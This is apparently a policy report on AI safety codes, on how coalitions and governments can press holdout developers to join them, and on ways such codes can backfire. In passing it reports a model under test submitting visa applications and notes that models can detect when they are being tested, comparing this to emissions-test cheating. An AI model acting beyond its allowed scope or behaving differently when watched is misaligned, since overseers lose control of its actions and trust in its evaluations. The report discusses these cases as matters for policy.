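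The results were limited. Home Depot had promised to favor certified wood, not to stop selling uncertified wood, and little certified wood was available. By its own account, its sales of certified wood grew more than tenfold in about three years, but they remained a small share of the wood it sold. Many large American timber companies chose a rival certificate that their own trade association had created. Most certified forests are in Europe and North America, while much of the worst destruction is in the tropics, where farmers often clear land for cattle and crops that a lumber retailer doesn't buy.

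An AI certificate could fail in the same ways, by going mainly to developers that were already careful or by losing out to a certificate that is easier to get. The Home Depot campaign also took two years, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

### Investors

Investors can refuse to fund a private company or vote against the management of a listed one. They have the most influence just before a company raises money. After that, shareholders usually have to wait for the annual meeting, where most proposals are only advisory. In 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, a lot for a proposal that management opposed, but Apple was free to ignore the result. In November 2025, the US securities regulator said it would mostly stop ruling on whether companies could leave such proposals off the ballot, which made them easier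 to exclude.

Shareholder votes have even less effect when a founder holds shares that carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta. If he voted against joining a safety code and every other shareholder voted for it, the proposal would lose by about 60 to 40.

Risk disclosures may be more useful. Listed American companies, and those preparing to list, have to describe the main risks to their business in their filings, and investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic admitted in such a filing in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Investors could ask a holdout to state in its filings whether it follows a safety code, who audits it and when the last audit took place. Lawyers will try to keep the answers vague, so investors should ask for the auditor's name and the date of the audit.

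A stock listing can also lead a company to trim its safety work. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among other teams as part of streamlining before a listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it still had strong research leaders for each major risk.

### Fair criticism and a holdout's reply

Members of a coalition compete with the holdouts they criticise, so they have a commercial reason to exaggerate. In the xAI case, anyone could check Marks's claim that the company had published no record of its safety tests. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025) went further and reported that xAI had released the model without essential internal evaluations. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. Outsiders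 had good evidence that xAI had not published its safety tests, but not that it had failed to run them.

A company that criticizes another should also apply the same standard to itself. Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the accompanying cards. The critic should also give the other company a chance to reply, and stop criticizing once that company has fixed the problem. If a member's salespeople tell customers that a rival's model is dangerous just because the rival hasn't signed the code, they are attacking a competitor. The engineering society in the boiler case lost in court over a similar misuse of its safety code.

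A holdout may also have a reasonable objection to the code. Microsoft didn't sign the Accord, but it wants the law to require tests before release. Mistral told Axios that its customers can build their own safety controls into its open models, and that it is risky for "a handful of companies" to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral's argument has some merit, because independent researchers can examine an open model much more freely than a closed one. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, and a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

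Under a long-standing rule called "comply or explain", listed British companies either follow a governance code or say publicly why they don't. A safety code could treat holdouts the same way. A holdout would name the clause it rejects, describe what it does instead, and let an independent auditor check that it does so. The coalition would publish this reply next to its own criticism. If a holdout rejects the whole code and offers nothing that anyone can check, people have little reason to believe that it objects only to the wording.

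### Matching the pressure to the holdout

The table gives rough judgements, and some companies belong in more than one row. Meta, for example, is both publicly traded and controlled by its founder. A state-backed developer is the hardest to influence, because its government can replace lost income and may punish staff who protest.

| Kind of holdout | Staff | Customers | Investors | Rankings and press | Most promising demand |
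|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company with dispersed shareholders | Strong if key researchers are hard to replace | Strong if it sells mainly to businesses | Moderate; votes are slow, disclosures more useful | Moderate | State in filings which code it follows and who audits it |
| Founder-controlled company | Strong if researchers can easily move to a rival | Moderate; weak if other businesses pay for its AI | Weak, except when it needs new money | Moderate if the founder cares about reputation | Publish a specific missing report by a fixed date |
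| Open-weight developer | Moderate; many staff believe in openness | Weak for downloads, moderate for paid services | Moderate if it still needs funding | Moderate, if the critics accept open models in principle | Let an outside auditor test each model before its release |
| State-backed developer | Very weak; protest may be dangerous | Weak at home, moderate abroad | Very weak | Weak, unless the state wants foreign approval | Publish test results that foreign buyers can check |

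## Using governments and suppliers to reach developers that still refuse

A founder-controlled developer with loyal staff and few business customers can ignore petitions, rankings and certificates. It has more to fear from a government that can stop it from selling its models, or a supplier that can withhold chips. Governments and suppliers can strengthen a code they didn't write, but they also have their own aims.

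### Four ways for a government to back a code

The mildest way to press a developer that refuses is to threaten a law. Suppose the code costs each of six developers $300 million a year and the threatened law would cost each $900 million. All six would prefer the code, but each may hope that the other five will do enough to satisfy the government. The threat works better if the law would apply only to companies outside the code, because a holdout then can't rely on the others. The threat also has to be believable. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the Accord, the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, so Microsoft and Amazon had little reason to fear a law if they didn't sign.

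A government can also treat compliance with the code as proof that a company meets an existing law, as the EU does.

Governments could also buy only from members. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A holdout that lost a full $200 million contract would give up $80 million in profit, at the 40 cents on the dollar assumed earlier. That is much less than the $300 million a year it would spend on joining. For the loss to outweigh the cost of joining, governments would have to buy much more, or private buyers would have to adopt the same rule.

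The strongest way to back a code is to make membership a condition of selling at all, which normally takes a law. A stock exchange can set a similar condition for the companies it lists. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has asked the SEC, the US securities regulator, to approve AI safety standards with a yearly independent examination and public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). A company that dislikes such a rule can list elsewhere, so the rule would matter far more if Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange adopted it.

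### The EU Code and the companies that did not sign it

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has to obey the AI Act, whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. When the Code took effect, observers also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

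The Commission's list had 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. The companies no longer listed are small, and none is a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are still on the list.

Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the Accord but signed this much more demanding Code. They most likely accepted stricter terms in Europe than they would in Washington because the Code has a law behind it. Meta, which drafted the Accord, refused to sign the Code. Meta's Joel Kaplan said that it created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign either. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. xAI therefore has to show by other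 means that it meets those parts of the Act, but letting companies sign by chapter did at least get it to accept the safety rules.

Until 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office could do little to a company that refused. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $200 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is $6 billion.

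The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission didn't name them. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the small Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, says that developers who had skipped those talks got the sternest requests on copyright and transparency. If so, a developer's refusal to talk to the Commission may have affected the requests more than its refusal to sign the code.

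There is no public sign yet that the Office has treated Meta more harshly than the signatories. But the Code already affects companies that rejected it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. A company that hasn't signed still has to explain how it complies with each chapter.

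But enforcement may be slow. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Under a draft procedure described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help a small team, but a fine imposed five years late would apply to a model nobody uses any more. Restricting access to a model would take effect much sooner.

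### How American brokers came to have no choice

FINRA, the model for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. Its predecessor began under a 1938 law that let brokers register associations with the SEC. Joining was optional at first, but the law let an association bar its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other. A firm that stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public, so it could hardly compete in much of the business. The arrangement would have looked like an illegal boycott without that law.

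Congress removed the remaining choice in 1983. A firm that trades securities for the public must register with the SEC, and nearly every registered firm must also belong to FINRA. FINRA sets exams for brokers, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

Compulsory membership doesn't guarantee strict enforcement. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". A consultancy found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year.

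An AI version would need new legislation. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such a body and supervise it, and that authority was written for securities. Courts may also limit a private body's power over its members. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, because it found that a private body probably can't make such a decision alone. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper on the same problem for AI. A government agency should therefore make the final decision to bar a developer from the market.

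### Three proposals from the heads of AI companies

Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each proposed a stronger system in the summer of 2026.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body like FINRA, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on regularly updated tests. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, all frontier models, open or closed, would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States, wherever they came from. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

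Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes compulsory testing for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could do the testing itself or authorise private testers, and could block or reverse a release.

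Altman proposes a US-led international forum with government representatives and independent experts. It would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to an article quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A standards body under federal oversight | The government, using outside tests | An international forum led by the United States |
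| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Unsettled; it depends on who does the testing | Unsettled |
| What happens to a refuser | Nothing at first; later, no US deployment | The government can block the release | It loses access to the technology |

The weak point of Hassabis's plan is the change from voluntary to compulsory testing. This would happen once the assessment works, but he sets no date and doesn't say who would decide whether it works. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio made much the same point in Kahn's newsletter when he called for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. Amodei's plan could stop a developer that refuses from the day the law took effect, but Congress would have to pass it first. The two plans could be combined if the law that created Hassabis's body also set a date for compulsory testing.

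Funding is the other difficulty. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers who pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. They would also put several years of funding and access to models, including internal ones, into the same agreement, so a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. Transluce's and METR's current terms let the developer refuse requests for more access, and this agreement would close that gap.

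Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The administration considered a similar plan in July, but no federal body of this kind existed by early December.

### What Washington has done without a new law

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. About ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. Fable 5 returned at the start of July. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions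 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the result was licensing in practice.

A government that can force a company to withdraw a model within days can put a lot of pressure on a holdout. But the administration has kept most of the framework secret, so companies don't know what standard to meet. A safety code could supply that standard. If the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't hold up a model that had passed the code's tests, unless new evidence of danger appeared, a developer would gain weeks of sales by joining, which would appeal even to a company that cares little about safety.

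The White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has less formal power because no statute gives it authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who runs the FTC. These officials have considerable powers in their own jobs, so developers have reason to take the task force's requests seriously.

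In October, it told developers to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. The directive followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they named no penalty. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

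The directive addresses all AI companies, not just the six that signed the Accord. If it defined rogue behaviour, set a deadline in days and stated a penalty, it could impose on holdouts one of the duties that members accept.

### When the government punishes a company that wanted limits

Government pressure can also fall on developers that seek safety restrictions. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use the Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Four days after the ruling, Amodei signed the Accord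 at the White House.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

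The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any safety code. A developer needs some ability to influence its models after delivery if it is to monitor them, update their safeguards or shut them down in an emergency. If a developer can lose government contracts for having that ability, a policy of buying only from code members could turn into one of buying only from companies that give up control. A law that backs a code should therefore say that no agency may exclude a company for following the code. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to block models to the four listed dangers and protect companies against political favouritism, and other kinds of government pressure need the same limits.

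### Chip and cloud suppliers

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that suppliers can hardly miss it. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 32,000 chips three months if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. A cloud company could require any customer renting that many chips to show a valid safety certificate. It wouldn't need to inspect the model, and it shouldn't, because the big cloud companies also build models and would learn a rival's plans.

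Nvidia makes most of the chips and signed the Accord. But the Accord's controls apply to a company's own models, and it doesn't require Nvidia to check its customers. Nvidia would also lose sales by turning a developer away. Two of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft and Amazon, aren't in the Accord.

A joint refusal to supply holdouts would also carry the legal risks of a boycott. Each supplier could decide alone, but a holdout would then move to the one with the loosest rules. A legal requirement on all suppliers would solve both problems, but it would be slow to affect developers such as xAI or Meta, which already own large data centres and the chips in them.

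The US government already uses chips as leverage against China. Since 19 November, companies have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power completely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). But Moonshot can't regain access by adopting a safety code, so the rule may slow the company without giving it any reason to be more careful. The government could change that by offering licences to developers that let independent auditors test their models.

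### The climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus worked out how large a penalty on outsiders has to be to make them join. Countries in his club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no effective club lasted. At $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100, even a 10% tariff left many outside because joining would have cost them more than the tariff.

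Suppose a country sells $200 billion of goods a year to the club and joining would cost it $4 billion. A 3% tariff would cost it up to $6 billion, so it joins. If a stricter target raised the cost of joining to $16 billion, the tariff would have to exceed 8%.

Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because a tariff on their carbon content alone would be too small to change anyone's decision. A modest tariff also earns money for the members, so the threat to impose it is credible, unlike a threat to cancel a code if one lab refuses.

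### Chinese and open-weight developers

The closest equivalent for AI is to keep uncertified models out of the members' markets. In an invented example, joining costs $300 million and developers make 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. An American developer with $50 billion in yearly sales, 90% of them in members' markets, would lose $18 billion in profit by refusing. A Chinese developer with $2 billion in sales, 10% of them in those markets, would lose only $80 million, so it would stay out. Exclusion puts less pressure on any company that sells mostly in a home market outside the membership.

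The penalty is even weaker for open-weight models, because the developer earns nothing from downloads and so loses no income when a government bans them. A government could instead stop cloud and software companies from selling services that run on uncertified open models. That would reduce the developer's influence abroad and its hosting income, but people would keep using the copies they already have.

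Nordhaus's own version, a tariff on all of a country's goods, would be big enough. China exports roughly $1 trillion of goods a year to the United States and the EU, so a 3% tariff could cost it up to $30 billion a year, and Beijing could order its developers to comply. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate, and China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which many industries need. American tariffs on Chinese goods are already far above 3%, so three more points would add little pressure. The Chinese government may also value a military lead in AI more than any sum a tariff could cost it.

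Altman's incentive, access to American models, has lost some of its value too. Kahn reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Access to European customers may be a stronger incentive for some Chinese developers, since the AI Act already applies to those that sell in Europe.

China would probably accept rules more readily if it had helped write them. Xi Jinping is promoting his own World AI Cooperation Organization. Nguyen and colleagues expect even American allies to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry, and would reserve seats for allied governments. A code meant to reach China would need to include a role for Chinese experts as well, perhaps starting with shared tests for biological and cyber risks that every government has reason to fear. Even then, a state building a model only for its own military would not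 need foreign customers or a certificate, so governments would have to negotiate limits on such models directly with each other.

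## How a safety coalition can do harm

When governments and suppliers back a code, developers find it hard to refuse, even if the code is flawed. Competitors that meet regularly to discuss safety can also agree to do less safety work. Even when every member means well, a code can shut out useful rivals or reassure people about risks that should still worry them.

### Holding safety back

A new safety feature costs money, and once one company offers it, customers and regulators may expect it from everyone. Competitors therefore share an interest in nobody going first, and a joint technical committee gives them a place to agree on that.

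American carmakers agreed in 1953 to pool their research on exhaust pollution. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest and their trade association, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing on cleaner cars. According to TIME, the government accused them of agreeing to a one-year delay in introducing a part that fed unburned gases back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. It also accused executives of lying when they said it was "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models.

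Outside companies had already tested that claim. California law required exhaust controls once the state had certified two devices, and in June 1964 the state approved four, none of them from a carmaker. Two months later, the carmakers said they would meet the 1966 deadline after all, according to Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*. They used simple engine adjustments that Chrysler had known about since 1957. Most of the outside companies stopped or shelved their own programmes.

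The lawsuit began with a 1964 speech by S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control in Los Angeles. He complained that the 1953 agreement seemed to guarantee that no manufacturer would "break ranks". The consumer advocate Ralph Nader briefed the Justice Department, and Los Angeles County asked for an investigation. The carmakers settled in September 1969 without admitting anything, so the case never established whether they had conspired. The judge who approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) noted that an 18-month grand jury had ended without an indictment, and called the government's theory "novel and unadjudicated". But a Justice Department memo that a congressman made public in 1971 had recommended criminal proceedings.

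The evidence against the German carmakers is stronger because they admitted taking part. Many diesel cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and a car with a bigger tank can use more of it between refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges at regular technical meetings. *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, CleanTechnica's reprint of the Commission's announcement, says they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing on it. According to CarExpert, the companies said the smaller tanks were meant to make refilling convenient for customers.

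Volkswagen agreed to pay about €502 million in fines and BMW about €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. Secret agreements among AI developers would probably come to light in the same way, when one member confessed to avoid a fine.

An AI version could start innocently. One lab builds an expensive monitoring system, the others call it immature, and all six agree to wait until everyone is ready. But joint technical work doesn't have to end this way, and Chrysler had a point when it warned that the 1969 suit would "inevitably inhibit" cooperation against pollution. *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the European Commission to the German carmakers, lists cooperation that the Commission saw no reason to act against. This included a standard filler neck for AdBlue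 and minimum quality requirements for parts, which each company was free to exceed.

The officials also accepted a common position on future laws, provided the companies didn't use it to coordinate their market behaviour. The stricter American settlement barred the carmakers from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). An AI code should lean towards the American rule and let each lab tell regulators separately what it thinks is feasible.

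One warning sign is that most members' safeguards only meet the code's minimum, especially if some members used to do more. Another is that members say a safeguard is impossible until an outsider builds it.

### Shutting out smaller developers

Safety rules have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small developer's sales. The shared audits priced earlier came to $4 million a year per member, which is 0.02% of sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year and 40% for one that sells $10 million. Members that control the tests can also choose ones that favor their own products, as steel conduit makers tried to do with the electrical code.

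Critics say safety rules are meant to shut out competitors. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that Dario Amodei's warnings would conveniently crush Anthropic's competitors. Miller expects that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complex rules, and that limits on open models would drive customers to companies like Anthropic. He offers no evidence that Amodei is insincere, but a rule can keep small companies out whatever its author believed.

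No AI code has been strict enough for long enough to measure this effect. The nearest good evidence comes from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

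The usual way to protect small developers from compliance costs is to exempt them. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a training run that reaches it needs about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A start-up would not reach that threshold by accident, and a $4 million audit would add only 3% to the cost of the run. California's SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

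This works less well over time. If an outside body lowers the threshold to keep up with efficiency that triples every year, after two years the rule covers training runs that cost about $16 million, and the same audit adds a quarter to their cost. The hacking rule drafted earlier has a similar flaw because it covers every model "derived from" a large one, including an open model that a start-up downloads and adapts for dentists. The original developer should do most of the testing, and the start-up should test only what it changed.

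An observer could check whether a code is shutting companies out by comparing how often members and outsiders pass the tests and how long each group waits for a result. It is also suspicious if members never fail tests they helped write.

### Calming the public and delaying laws

A signed code gives lawmakers a reason to wait. If the companies then carry on as before, the public has gone without a law and gained nothing in return. Weakly enforced codes also attract the companies with the most to hide, so people may be most misled when they are most reassured to see a company sign.

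The American carmakers' joint research served as this kind of reassurance for years. Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, began writing to them about exhaust fumes in 1953. Ford replied that the fumes were not a problem, and the industry later told him that a joint study was under way. In 1955, it told him that recommendations would come soon, and later that the goal was the 1958 model year. New cars in California got exhaust controls for the 1966 model year, and only because state law required them.

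The dates mostly don't support blaming the Accord for the failure of AI safety bills in Congress. On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A day later, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three other proposals, none of which had a date for a vote. By 16 September, the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

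Kennedy then tried to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 17 September 2026). On the morning of the signing, hours before the White House lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the wider negotiations had also stalled.

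The bills had stalled before the Accord, but it may have made them harder to revive. At the launch, the vice president praised cooperation over regulation, and Basu summed up the day's terms as "police yourselves". Two days after the signing, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill too. However, the administration was already hostile to such laws before the Accord. Earlier in September, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

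The evidence of delay would be stronger if a senator who supported the draft in September later cited the Accord as a reason to drop it. It would be clearer still if a member cited its own code while lobbying against a bill with the same requirements.

Codes can also aid legislation by giving lawmakers wording that companies have already tried. SB 53, for example, now requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that some of them first wrote voluntarily.

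### Spending safety gains on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a harm that doesn't require bad faith. Three identical labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses once how much to use for making models more capable, and gives customers the rest. The danger grows as models become more capable and as they improve faster, while accumulated safety knowledge reduces it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

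A lab that slows down makes everyone safer but risks losing the market. In the model, it accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the hazard (the monthly danger, added up over the whole race) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a lab values income that arrives a month later. κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is that prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, a reduction of just 0.25% would be enough, because nobody would lose ground and the labs would count the whole danger instead of a third of it.

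The racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The Accord requires audits but doesn't limit speed. Suppose the audits made safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But going faster is now less dangerous and the prize is as big as before, so each lab raises its research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. This increase cancels 3 of the 12 points, or 26% of the gain. If safety research were 50% more productive, the labs' response would cancel 34%. Across the improvements Gan tried, it cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

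The labs still end up safer than before, so this is no reason to abandon audits. The direction of the effect is also easier to believe than its size, because the figures depend on an illustrative scenario. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ to make the labs choose to use half of their computing power for research. The model therefore doesn't measure how strongly real labs chase the prize. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the 8.3% falls to 1.7%. If the race lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ fits. And an auditor who only checks paperwork wouldn't make safety research more productive.

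Large labs could also use the model to argue for keeping others out. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five, because each extra rival makes the rest race harder. Yet Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race too. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs release. A coalition that cites this model to justify excluding open developers should still have to explain why it ignores the finding on openness.

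The most direct remedy is a shared limit on capability research, but that is also the term most likely to need the antitrust exemption that companies and their critics are arguing over. Meanwhile, observers can watch how companies use better tools. If a new tool halves the work of testing a model and the company then halves its testing period, it has used the tool to move faster.

### Handing the lead to careless developers

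Members that slow down may lose customers, investors and eventually the lead to holdouts. In the earlier calculation, two holdouts that sped up canceled out the improvements of four members.

Gan's model is more encouraging. When one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two also slow, from 50% to 35%, because each now has a better chance of winning and so more to lose from a catastrophe. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. But when the prize is small compared with what the labs are worth without it, a little restraint by one lab makes its rivals speed up. All the labs in the model also understand the danger, and a developer that dismisses it would not have the same reason to slow down.

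A code can require measures that cause members little or no delay, such as protecting model weights better or monitoring models more closely, even while a careless rival is close behind. Measures that cause longer delays are riskier and should wait until the main rivals have joined.

An early sign of this harm would be a rise in holdouts' share of frontier computing power, or of the top test results, after a new duty takes effect. That share can rise for other reasons, so a coalition should check whether it rises more after duties that slow members down than after duties that don't.

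### Missing the same danger

If every member uses the same tests, every member can miss the same thing. Carmakers in Europe, for example, all had to pass the same laboratory test for diesel emissions. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, which on average emitted about seven times the EU's latest limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had programmed cars to recognise the test, but the test was also much gentler than real driving, so a manufacturer could pass it without cheating. AI models that can tell when someone is testing them create the same problem.

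It would be a mistake to let every lab use only its own tests. Suppose six labs' models all have the same hidden flaw, and any single test has a 10% chance of missing it. With one shared test, there is a 10% chance that all six labs miss the flaw, and otherwise they all find it. With six different tests that fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is one in a million, but the chance that at least one lab misses it and releases a dangerous model is 47%. Different tests are better only if a lab that finds the flaw tells the others. Real tests resemble each other, so the chance that they all fail is much higher than one in a million.

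A coalition is probably doing this harm if its members almost always pass the shared tests but outside researchers keep finding the same weakness in several members' models.

### A checklist of safeguards

The 1969 settlement also barred the American carmakers from sharing confidential information about their emission controls, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. Such a ban would be too strict for an AI code, because its members need to warn each other about dangers. The first safeguard in the table instead requires members to file their technical agreements with a competition authority.

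| Harm | Safeguard | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding safety back | The code sets only minimums. Any member can introduce a better safeguard without consulting the others, and members file every technical agreement with a competition authority. | The competition authority |
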